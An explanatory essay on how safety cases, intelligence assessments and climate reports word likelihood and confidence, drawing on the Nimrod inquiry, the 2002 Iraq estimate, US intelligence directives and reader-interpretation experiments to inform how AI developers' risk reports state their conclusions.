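The formula used to combine confidence levels can affect the result more than the evidence does. Suppose a method averages confidence over 20 hazards, with 98% for 19 of them and zero for the last because nobody has studied it. The average is 93%, which looks reassuring even though the unstudied hazard could be the one that destroys the system. Multiplying the figures would give zero, but it would also give a very low figure for a long argument in which every step is good.

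Two reviewers of the DeepMind case had a similar experience when they used a formal method to weigh some of its evidence. They found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from several angles, but the numbers were "not directly useful". Such estimates seem worth making to find weak steps, but a developer that put the resulting percentage in a summary would be adding another headline conclusion with too little evidence.

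### The Nimrod safety case

Engineers have had much longer than AI developers to learn how safety cases fail. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers.

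BAE Systems, an aerospace company, carried out the first two phases of the work and handed the results to the Ministry of Defence in 2004. It gave the impression that it had finished the task and the aircraft could be considered acceptably safe to operate. But it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately not disclosed the scale of these gaps at the handover meetings.

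Outside checks did not catch the problem. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's project team then assessed the outstanding hazards and rated the fire risk from a hot-air duct close to the fuel system as "tolerable". The inquiry concluded that this duct most probably ignited the fuel. Haddon-Cave blamed much of the failure on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People already believed the top claim, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

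The format partly worked, because the safety case recorded the open and unclassified hazards. The failure came when people passed on the conclusion without them. If BAE Systems had put the 40% and 30% figures beside the words "acceptably safe", the ministry could hardly have accepted the work as complete. A developer that publishes a safety case for an AI model could likewise state, next to the top claim, how many doubts remain open and which could overturn it.

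Haddon-Cave recommended a new, independent authority for military airworthiness. He also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to shift attention from proving that a system is safe to finding out how it might not be. He wanted them to be succinct, easy to understand, light on documents, and produced by people who know the system well. Anthropic's choice of "risk report" over "safety case" fits his proposed renaming. The August report is 186 pages long by thezvi's count, which is harder to reconcile with his advice to be succinct.

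## What rules do intelligence agencies follow when they state a judgment?

Intelligence agencies have written rules for how analysts word a judgment, state their confidence in it and describe their sources. Readers of intelligence reports, like readers of an AI developer's report, cannot see most of the evidence, and many see only the summary. The agencies adopted the rules piecemeal, mostly after a judgment had misled the people who relied on it.

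### The odds behind "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told the government that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

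Kent then asked the other members of the board, whose answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. They had all worked on the sentence and approved it, but they disagreed about how great the danger was. The estimate was the 29th in its series, and Kent wondered whether there had been similar unnoticed disagreements about the earlier ones.

He and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to give the words fixed meanings. They first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and settled on five terms: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). No term covers a chance between 12% and 20%.

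Kent kept the word "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted writers to use it without any modifier. "Serious possibility" broke this rule by hinting at odds without stating them. He also noticed that hedges multiply if readers take them literally. If "we believe" means 75% and "likely" means 75%, then "we believe it likely" means

0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 56%

although the writer almost always means 75%.

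A 30% chance of something terrible matters a great deal, but a writer who calls it "improbable" will sound dismissive. Kent had no neat solution to this problem and advised only that writers use a few more words in such cases.

Many colleagues resisted fixed definitions. Kent called them the "poets" because they thought that language could convey only a general impression of likelihood and that defining the terms gave false precision. He gave up hope of a binding vocabulary, though the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) later printed his table inside the cover of its estimates, according to *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014). Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published the same year as Kent's article, reported general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement on other terms. Later researchers have used controlled experiments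 to test how readers interpret such words.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

Kent's colleagues had tried to signal doubt, but in October 2002 US agencies stated several uncertain judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as facts. The judgments appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials. The United States invaded Iraq five months later.

In its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that most of the estimate's major key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

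| Key judgment in the estimate | What the committee found in the reporting |
|---|---|
| Iraq "is reconstituting its nuclear program" | Iraq was buying equipment with possible nuclear uses, all of which also had ordinary military or industrial uses |
| Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" | Iraq was able to make them and had not fully accounted for its stocks from before the 1991 war |
| Most elements of the biological weapons programme were larger and more advanced than before that war | Iraq was renovating or expanding old facilities, but few reports tied the work to weapons |
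| A small unmanned aircraft was "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents" | Iraq was developing the aircraft, but no report gave this as its purpose |

The committee thought analysts could reasonably have concluded that Iraq *may* have kept weapons from before 1991, but the analysts did not have enough information to write that it "has" them. The committee did find the judgments about Iraq's continued development of banned ballistic missiles reasonable.

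This finding concerned whether the evidence supported the judgments, not whether they were true. While analysing the prewar material, the committee's staff tried to ignore what investigators had learned in Iraq after the invasion. The committee wrote that an analyst can "perform meticulous and skillful analysis and be completely wrong", and that careless work can turn out to be right.

When the estimate admitted uncertainty, the admission sometimes made Iraq look more dangerous. The estimate said that Iraq was so good at hiding its efforts that analysts were probably seeing "only a portion" of them. The committee pointed out that there might also be gaps in the evidence because the programmes were dormant, a possibility the estimate did not explain.

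The committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, along with poor management and weak intelligence collection. For example, analysts argued that Iraq would buy equipment through front companies only if it wanted the equipment for weapons. But Iraq also used them to buy legitimate goods, partly because the United Nations' approval process was slow. The agencies also produced the estimate quickly. Officials received the order by 12 September and approved the final text on 1 October, without sending the draft to outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced it thought outsiders would have been "an amen chorus" and doubted that they would have helped.

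### What the public version left out

The CIA released an unclassified paper on the same subject in October 2002, the only version most citizens could read. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* compares a passage on chemical weapons in the two versions, and the Senate committee's report describes the other differences.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
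| Chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents", "probably including" the same four |
| Unmanned aircraft | A footnote by the Air Force, which thought other missions more likely than delivering biological weapons | No dissent |
| A second disputed judgment | The names of the dissenting agencies | A dissent without the names |

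In the first row, removing "We assess that" turned an assessment into a statement of fact. The public paper adds the word "probably", but it applies only to which chemicals Iraq was making, so a reader would have thought the production itself was certain.

The committee concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public" (quoted on the blog Progress Pond). It also found that the dissenting agencies in both disputes were widely regarded as the leading experts. Readers who knew that the Air Force disagreed about aircraft could have given its objection proper weight.

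Shortening doesn't fully explain the paper's wording. Prados points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft dates from July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate that the paper supposedly summarised. He sees the paper as part of a campaign to build support for the invasion. The Senate committee's 2004 report found no evidence that political pressure caused the agencies' exaggerations. Both views can be right, because officials may have exaggerated in the classified estimate for one reason and published a firmer version for another. The White House didn't approve the release of a further version of the estimate until July 2003, after the invasion, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents.

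Britain had a similar failure. In September 2002, the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, its senior intelligence body. Lord Butler's official inquiry, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), found that the committee had warned ministers about the limits of the intelligence but that the dossier did not make these warnings clear enough. The dossier's judgments went to the outer limit of what the intelligence could support, though not beyond it, and readers could easily have assumed that the evidence was firmer. Butler also criticised the dossier for claiming that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes without explaining that this was thought to refer to battlefield weapons.

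Kent knew how easily a conclusion could be separated from its warnings. His office once had to produce tables about a weapons stockpile from little more than assumptions, so it printed a notice over them in red saying not to use them without the accompanying cautions.

### The nine tradecraft standards

In 2004, Congress required evaluators to check whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty and confidence. The main rules are now in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, issued in January 2015 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI has since made technical amendments, such as requiring annual training, but the substance of the directive has not changed.

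The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft standards" for the content of written analysis.

| Subject | What the analyst must do |
|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods |
| Uncertainty | Express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments |
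| Evidence and judgment | Separate information from assumptions and conclusions |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations and outcomes |
| Relevance | Address what the findings mean for the reader's work |
| Argument | Put a clear main message first, support it and acknowledge important contrary evidence |
| Change | Explain how a major judgment differs from earlier ones or agrees with them |
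| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment possible and state it precisely |
| Visuals | Use tables, maps and charts where they make the message clearer |

Several of these standards address the failures over Iraq. Under the third, analysts must state any assumption that serves as "the linchpin of an argument" and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Had this standard applied in 2002, analysts would have had to state their assumption that Iraq's secret purchases were for weapons. An official could then have asked whether Iraq also bought things in secret for other purposes.

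The standard on alternatives is especially important when an unlikely event would have severe effects. Analysts should also name indicators, which are observations that would change how likely they think an alternative is.

Under the accuracy standard, analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", and they must state the likelihood, timing and nature of an event clearly enough for someone to check the judgment later. A report that hedged every sentence would therefore break the rules, just as an overconfident one would.

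The agencies have to enforce the standards as well as teach them. Each must regularly review its own reports against the nine standards, and ODNI reviews reports across all the agencies and prepares the results for Congress. Analysts who think someone has distorted their work can complain to an independent ombudsman, usually after trying their own agency's procedures. Researchers have separately studied whether such rules make judgments more accurate.

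### Three scales for likelihood

Under Directive 203, analysts who express likelihood must use one of two matching sets of seven terms. British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for analytic standards across the British government. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, has its own scale, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out in a 2010 guidance note for its authors. The table gives the main terms on all three scales.

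| US Directive 203 | British yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
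| Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The US ranges meet at their edges, while the British ones have gaps between them. A British analyst who puts a chance at 22% has to choose between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely". The gaps can be useful because few intelligence judgments are precise enough to distinguish 19% from 21%, and a gap discourages readers from giving the boundary much weight.

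The IPCC's probability ranges overlap. Anything "very likely" is also "likely", because "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. The panel can also use narrower terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95% or more.

The same words can therefore mean different things, so readers need to know which scale the writer used. A US analyst would call a 15% chance "very unlikely" and a 3% chance "almost no chance", while the IPCC would call them "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

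Kent would have objected to Britain's "realistic possibility" because he wanted "possibility" used without an adjective. The British yardstick does give the phrase a number, which "serious possibility" never had, but a reader who hasn't seen the yardstick could still take the phrase to mean a 10% chance.

The US scale goes no lower than 1%. This hardly matters for most questions about foreign governments, since analysts could rarely justify a more precise figure. It does matter for catastrophes, where a chance of 1 in 200 calls for very different precautions from a chance of 1 in 200,000. Directive 203 has no term for either probability, and the British and IPCC scales put both under their lowest term, so a writer who needs to distinguish them has to give numbers.

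### Why likelihood and confidence need separate sentences

Under Directive 203, an analyst's confidence in a judgment is separate from the likelihood of the event. Confidence may depend on the logic behind the judgment, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must explain what causes the uncertainty, such as old information or a gap in knowledge, and how far the judgment depends on assumptions.

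An analyst must not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Otherwise a reader could take "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack has almost no chance of happening.

To see why both statements matter, suppose a shipping company wants to know whether either of two foreign ports will close in January.

For the northern port, the analyst has one informant, whom nobody has been able to check. If the informant is sound, the chance of closure is 2%. If not, the analyst must fall back on the record of similar ports, which gives 22%. The analyst thinks that the informant is as likely to be sound as not, so the estimate is

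0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 22% = 12%

The analyst has forty years of records for the southern port. It closed in 12 of those 40 Januaries, or 30%, and nothing about the port has changed.

Under Directive 203, the analyst would write about the northern port: "Closure is very unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one informant we cannot check." About the southern port, the analyst would write: "Closure is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgment because it rests on forty years of records."

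The northern port is the safer choice today, but its rating could change tomorrow. If the company learns that the informant invented the story, the chance of closure rises from 12% to 22%, and the rating changes from "very unlikely" to "unlikely". If the informant proves reliable, the chance falls to 2%. At the southern port, one more January without a closure would lower the chance of closure only from 30% to about 29% (12 in 41).

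Paying someone to check the informant would therefore be worthwhile, but more research on the southern port would waste money, and the company should plan for that port to close about three years in ten. If the company had to commit its ships immediately, without learning anything more, only the 12% and the 30% would matter. Confidence is useful to readers who can wait, investigate or keep a fallback, because it indicates how much a judgment could change.

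Likelihood and confidence are distinct but not independent. Jeffrey Lewis (2008), in *Estimative Language, Then and Now*, objected to a 2007 US estimate in which agencies had "low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable nuclear material. He asked how evidence that justifies so little confidence could make anything probable. He also suspected that such wording mainly allowed officials to ignore the estimate.

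An event that was probable to begin with can remain probable when the evidence is poor, but poor evidence cannot justify an estimate near 0% or 100% unless the background rate is already close to it. At the northern port, even an informant who guaranteed that it would stay open could not have brought the estimate below 11%, because the 22% background rate still gets half of the weight. A judgment of "very unlikely, low confidence" makes sense for an event that is rare anyway. If the event is fairly common, the analyst has probably relied too heavily on the weak evidence.

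The IPCC rates confidence on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", according to how robust the evidence is and how well the lines of evidence agree. In its 2014 report on the impacts of climate change, a likelihood term implied high or very high confidence unless otherwise stated. The panel could still report a finding with low confidence, but usually did so without giving odds. The IPCC has no rule like the American one about separate sentences.

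### Does "moderate confidence" have an agreed meaning?

British assessments rate analytical confidence as low, moderate or high, and most US agencies use the same three levels. But US agencies have long disagreed on what the levels mean. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, described this disagreement in a 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024. Kent did not discuss confidence in his 1964 article. In the early 2000s, analysts began attaching confidence levels to more of their judgments without clear definitions, and the Iraq estimate was among the documents that used them.

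The DIA had made an earlier attempt to separate likelihood from confidence. In January 1976, it began adding a percentage to some judgments for the chance that they were right and a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources. Marchio recounts that the agency asked 750 readers for their views and received 128 replies. A majority liked the percentages, but there was "little enthusiasm" for the letters. The DIA kept the percentages and dropped the letters, so its readers no longer had a standard sign of how good the sources were. Only 17% of readers had replied, so it is hard to know whether most would have minded losing the letters.

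The first version of Directive 203, in June 2007, required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the term, so agencies interpreted it differently. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. Two agencies could therefore agree entirely about the evidence and still report different levels of confidence. The day after the directive appeared, the armed forces published doctrine that conflated probability and confidence, according to *Part 1* (2008), a post on the blog Sources and Methods.

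Senior officials complained that they couldn't follow the results. In 2013, ODNI told analysts on its most important reports to put the two statements in separate sentences, and in 2015 it extended the rule to every agency that used confidence levels. The university's researchers found that the confusion continued. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, and "moderate" seemed to have become the default confidence level for most reports.

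The researchers traced part of the problem to the concept of confidence itself, because the facts that make an event seem likely are often the same facts that make an analyst confident. In their invented example, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is plausible with moderate confidence, but they called it nonsensical to write that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade and then report low confidence. They offered four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or leave it alone. They asked for more research before anyone chose.

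The current directive lists what confidence "may be based on" but still does not state what separates high confidence from moderate or moderate from low. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, still includes Directive 203 and carries a notice that intelligence policies are under review. An individual agency may have a good definition, but a reader who compares reports from two agencies can't assume that "moderate" means the same in both. The explanation that follows the word "because" deserves more attention than the label.

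### Source descriptors and summary statements

A confidence level sums up the analyst's opinion of the sources in one word. Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, provides for several kinds of information that help readers form their own opinion. It applies to the types of report that each agency and ODNI have designated.

Analysts must add a numbered endnote, called a source reference citation, whenever they cite a source directly or when a judgment, confidence level or alternative view depends on a source. The endnote should point to the most original source available, so that readers reach the evidence rather than another summary. Background reading goes in a separate list, which analysts may not use merely to show how much they have read.

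A source descriptor is a short note on what affects the quality or credibility of a single source. It can cover how the source knew the information, how old the information is, whether anyone has checked it, and whether the source is biased or may be trying to deceive. The descriptor should preferably appear in the main text next to the claim. If it doesn't, it must go in the endnote.

In a source summary statement, the analyst assesses the sources as a whole, explaining their strengths and weaknesses, which matter most to the key judgments, and where they corroborate or contradict one another. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them. They become more important as the number of sources grows, because a reader can't easily tell from fifty endnotes that the conclusion depends on two of them.

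The Senate committee found a case that shows why descriptors matter. In January 2003, the CIA issued a paper on Iraq's links to terrorism that cited a series of meetings between Iraqi officials and al-Qaida. The information about the first three was from a single raw report. An earlier version of the paper, which went to fewer people, showed that this information came from a foreign government's intelligence service. The January version left this out, so its readers did not know that the source was a government that might have wanted to influence the United States.

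A descriptor could have fixed this in two sentences, for example: "All three meetings come from one report by a foreign government that may want to influence US policy. We have no independent confirmation." The paper did warn that its sources were of "varying reliability", and elsewhere it described many of them at length, but readers can't tell from a general warning which claims to doubt.

The estimate on Iraq's weapons had a comparable weakness. Most of the reporting on mobile biological weapons facilities came from one human source, to whom US intelligence never had direct access. A summary statement would have had to name this as a major weakness, because the judgment about the biological programme depended so heavily on that source.

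Directive 206 has a large exception for public reports, which agencies strip of sourcing information before release. This protects informants and collection methods, but it leaves the public with no means to assess the judgment. Even under today's rules, the public paper of October 2002 would have carried no source descriptors. The official record must keep the full sourcing, so an inquiry can recover it later.

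### How consistently do analysts grade their sources?

Many military and police forces grade the source and the report separately, because a trustworthy source can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. They use a letter for the source and a number for the information. The system is often called the Admiralty code, after its origins in British naval intelligence. The table gives the numbers as Kent described them.

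| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Quality of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent or reliable sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Probably false |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

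A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. One graded A5 comes from an excellent source but is probably false, perhaps because other evidence contradicts it. Kent disliked the third number because it put "possibly true" in the middle of a scale of odds, and he wanted to reserve the word for cases where no odds could be given. The first number, "confirmed", doesn't fit the scale either, because it describes what somebody did to check the report, while the next four describe how likely the report is to be true.

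The grades are useful only if analysts assign and read them consistently, and for more than fifty years researchers have doubted that they do. Baker, McKendry and Mace, in *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968), found that in grades from US Army exercises the letter and the number usually matched, as in B2 or C3. Some matching is natural, because reliable sources tend to give true reports. But if the two grades nearly always agree, the second adds little, and the people assigning them may be recording a single impression twice. Samet, in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975), found that army officers attached widely different probabilities to the same grade and gave more weight to the number than to the letter.

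More recently, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with 25 and 27 working analysts, reported in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*. Each analyst saw every combination of letter and number and judged the probability that the information was accurate. The researchers repeated ten of the items to test whether each analyst would give the same answer twice.

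The analysts treated the first three grades on each scale as broadly favourable and the next two as unfavourable, with "cannot be judged" in between. The further apart the letter and the number were, the less the analysts agreed with one another and the less consistent each was on the repeated items. The experiments were small, and the analysts saw only the grades, without a report. The result is still a problem for the system, because two grades are needed only when the letter and the number conflict.

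When a good source sends a bad report, a description in words can be more useful than a code such as "A5" because it can give the reason. For example, "This source has been right for ten years but is repeating what a colleague heard" explains the problem and suggests whom to ask next.

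## How do readers interpret cautious and confident wording?

Readers attach very different numbers to the same probability word, and many mistake a confidence level for a likelihood. The evidence comes mainly from experiments with sentences from climate reports and intelligence assessments, and partly from medicine and news. No published experiment seems to have tested how people read the ratings in a system card or risk report, so any conclusion about those documents has to be inferred from other fields. That inference is safer for words such as "unlikely", which developers and climate scientists use in much the same way, than for "very low risk", which can cover severity as well as probability and which none of these experiments tested.

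### The number behind the word

Juanchich (2020) points out in an article on the IPCC's vocabulary that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance. Kent's colleagues disagreed even more widely about the meaning of "serious possibility".

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues have tested the IPCC's likelihood terms on the public in several experiments. The largest involved more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported on the news site SciDev.Net. Participants read, among other sentences, that hot extremes and heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a chance of at least 90%. Most participants took it to mean about 70%, and only a small minority gave a figure over 90%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. The results were similar in all 17 languages.

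The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes readers' interpretations of probability words as regressive, meaning that readers underestimate the probability a writer intends by a high-probability word and overestimate it for a low-probability word. The ranges that readers give for neighbouring terms overlap heavily, and some readers put the terms in the wrong order.

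Part of this pull towards the middle is arithmetic. Someone who misunderstands a word meant as 97% has far more room to err downwards than upwards. If nine readers in ten understood it correctly and the tenth answered 50%, the average would be

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 92%

A few badly confused readers can lower the average a lot. But they don't explain the result for "very likely", because most people gave a figure near 70%.

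Probability words confuse some readers. In an online experiment, 1,202 people in Canada and the United States read a forecast that used NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Among those who saw only a word, the median answer was close to 50% for both words. More than a third of the people who saw NATO's full table and then a word without numbers answered within one percentage point of 50%. When the researchers excluded everyone who had answered that way, the medians for both words fell inside NATO's ranges. Some people may use 50% to mean "I don't know". The wording may also have prompted that answer, because the forecast was that "half" of a group of civilians would survive or die.

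Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, found that readers took milder words to mean probabilities slightly further from 50% than intended, rather than closer to it. They showed 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, eight statements from US intelligence reports. The average best estimate was 29% for "unlikely" and 73% for "likely", while the midpoints of the official US ranges are 32.5% and 67.5%. Budescu's participants in an earlier study had given 44% and 54% for the same words in sentences about the climate. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the IPCC's overlapping ranges or the change of subject could account for the difference. Because readings differ between studies, a writer can't correct for misreading by adding a fixed amount to every word.

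Readers disagreed more about the meaning of negative words than positive ones. Their best estimates had a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers spread around their average) of about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". One possible reason is that people notice events that don't happen less than events that do, so they get less practice judging what "unlikely" means. Most reassuring conclusions in AI reports are about something the developer thinks won't happen, so if the pattern carries over, developers are using the words readers agree on least.

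Training solves only part of the problem. Weather forecasters learn to associate words with specific numbers, but according to research that Wintle and colleagues cite, their interpretations still vary with context as much as other people's. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) found that a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts also understood the terms differently from their official definitions. They proposed basing scales on how people already use the words, and showed that readers understood such scales better than the official ones. Wintle and colleagues repeated the exercise with a larger sample of the public and found a closer match with the US scale, except for "unlikely", "likely" and the terms at the two ends.

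### A printed scale or numbers beside the words?

Organisations that define their terms usually put the definitions in a separate table and expect readers to consult it. Wintle and colleagues tested this by giving each participant the eight statements in one of four formats. The first had words only, the second had a link to the full US scale, and the third showed the definition when the reader hovered over the word. The fourth put the range in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

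Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probabilities that they thought the writer had in mind. The researchers then calculated how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one:

overlap = width of the shared part / distance from the lowest end of either range to the highest

A reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, while the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 percentage points (5–15%) of the 19 they cover together (1–20%), an overlap of about 53%.

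*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) objects that this formula gives readers lower scores for interpreting a term more precisely than the official range does. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is within the official 55–80% but scores 60%. Mandel and Irwin re-scored the data by the share of each reader's range that lies within the official one, which gives this reader 100%. They also dropped answers in which the lowest estimate exceeded the highest, whereas the original team had rearranged them.

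| Format | Overlap as Wintle and colleagues scored it | Overlap as Mandel and Irwin scored it | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Definition on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Numbers in the sentence | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The objection is fair, but the ranking of the formats hardly changes. Putting numbers in the sentence helped readers a lot, while linking to the scale helped a little.

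One reason is that only 47% of those with a link to the scale opened it, and they did so for an average of two statements out of eight. Even in this group, the overlap was only 44% by the original measure. Access to the scale helped even less in one of Budescu's studies of IPCC sentences, where 19% of best estimates were inside the official range with the scale available and 21% without it. Putting the numbers in the sentence raised the figure to 30%, so most readers still didn't accept the IPCC's meaning with the definition in front of them. Beliefs about climate change may be part of the reason, since they were related to how people read the words.

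A probability scale can work better when it is hard to miss. In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) gave participants descriptions of three military operations. They interpreted probability words better when the report included a scale or gave the probability range in the text.

Readers may not need the words if they have the numbers. In the experiment with NATO's scale, 69% of best estimates were inside the official range when people saw "likely" together with its numbers, the same as when they saw the numbers alone, compared with 40% when they saw only the word. Adding a word can even make estimates less accurate. Knapp, Gardner and Woolf found in 2016 that people overestimated the side effects of a cancer treatment much more when they read "common" beside "up to 1 in 10" than when they read only the figure.

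Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. Writers often resist numbers because they fear the opposite effect, that a precise figure will make readers too sure of themselves. When a Canadian intelligence unit added figures to its reports between 2004 and 2011, in the form "very unlikely (1/10)", its staff resisted at first but got used to it.

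Defining "very low" in an appendix or a separate policy would presumably help few readers, because few would look it up. Putting a number in the same cell of the rating table would probably help many more. Anthropic's February 2026 table had neither a definition nor a number.

### Why catastrophes change the reading

Weber and Hilton reported in 1990 that the number people attach to a probability word depends on how common the event it describes seems and how severe that event is. These two influences are hard to separate because very severe events are usually rare, and rarity should lower the number while severity seems to raise it. Harris and Corner separated them in experiments published in 2011 and found that people gave the same word a higher number when the outcome was worse, even when the background rate was the same.

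One explanation is that underestimating a severe danger does more harm than overestimating it, so people lean towards the higher estimate. The effect depends on how bad the outcome is, and describing the same outcome in gloomier terms may not produce it. In the NATO experiment, it made no difference whether the forecast was that half of the civilians would survive or that half would die.

Catastrophes are severe and very improbable, and both traits should make readers put too high a number on phrases such as "very unlikely". Wintle and colleagues found that people interpret "almost no chance" as higher than the official 1–5% even without any context. If a developer means 1 in 10,000 by "very unlikely" and a reader takes it to mean 5%, the reader's figure is 500 times the developer's. If the developer means 15%, which the US scale would also call "very unlikely", the reader's figure is a third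 of the developer's. Whether such words alarm readers or reassure them too much therefore depends on the number the developer had in mind, which most AI reports don't give.

### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can express the same probability but influence readers differently. "There is a small chance of a leak" makes people think of reasons why a leak might happen, while "a leak is unlikely" makes them think of reasons why it won't. Psychologists call this property directionality, and it can strongly affect decisions. When Teigen and Brun described a medical treatment as having "some possibility" of helping, almost three times as many people endorsed it as when they described its effectiveness as "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had assigned the same numbers to both phrases.

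People can also interpret low probabilities more pessimistically when they are expressed in words rather than equivalent numbers. This happened in four experiments, with between 201 and 696 participants each, in which people read a forecast by a hypothetical financial expert. The researchers attributed the difference to directionality.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that numbers do the opposite. In a safety rating, "catastrophe is very unlikely" therefore works partly as advice not to worry, while "there is a small chance of catastrophe" could rest on the same estimate and work partly as a warning. A reader who sees only one of these phrases can't easily tell how much of their reaction comes from the evidence rather than the wording.

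Severity and direction may also have opposing effects. A reader could take "very unlikely" to mean a fairly high probability because the outcome is terrible, but feel less need to act because the phrase draws attention to the event not happening. No experiment described here tested the two together.

People who want to persuade seem to take advantage of vagueness. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, ran two experiments in which senders could describe an estimate in numbers or in words. In the first, senders described the probabilities of abstract events to people online. In the second, academic researchers described effect sizes in economics papers to government policymakers. Senders used language strategically when they had an incentive to push the audience in one direction. A sender who knows the probability is 57% and wants the audience to think it is higher would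 have to lie to write "66%", but can truthfully write "it is probable", which may persuade just as well.

A developer has this kind of incentive when it describes the danger of its own product. The experiments don't show that any developer chose "very low" for this reason. Developers also have better reasons to avoid numbers, such as lacking a precise enough estimate.

### Can readers tell confidence from likelihood?

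Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, found that people can distinguish how likely something is from how confident an analyst is in that estimate, while later experiments found that people confuse the two. The results probably differ because the researchers described confidence differently.

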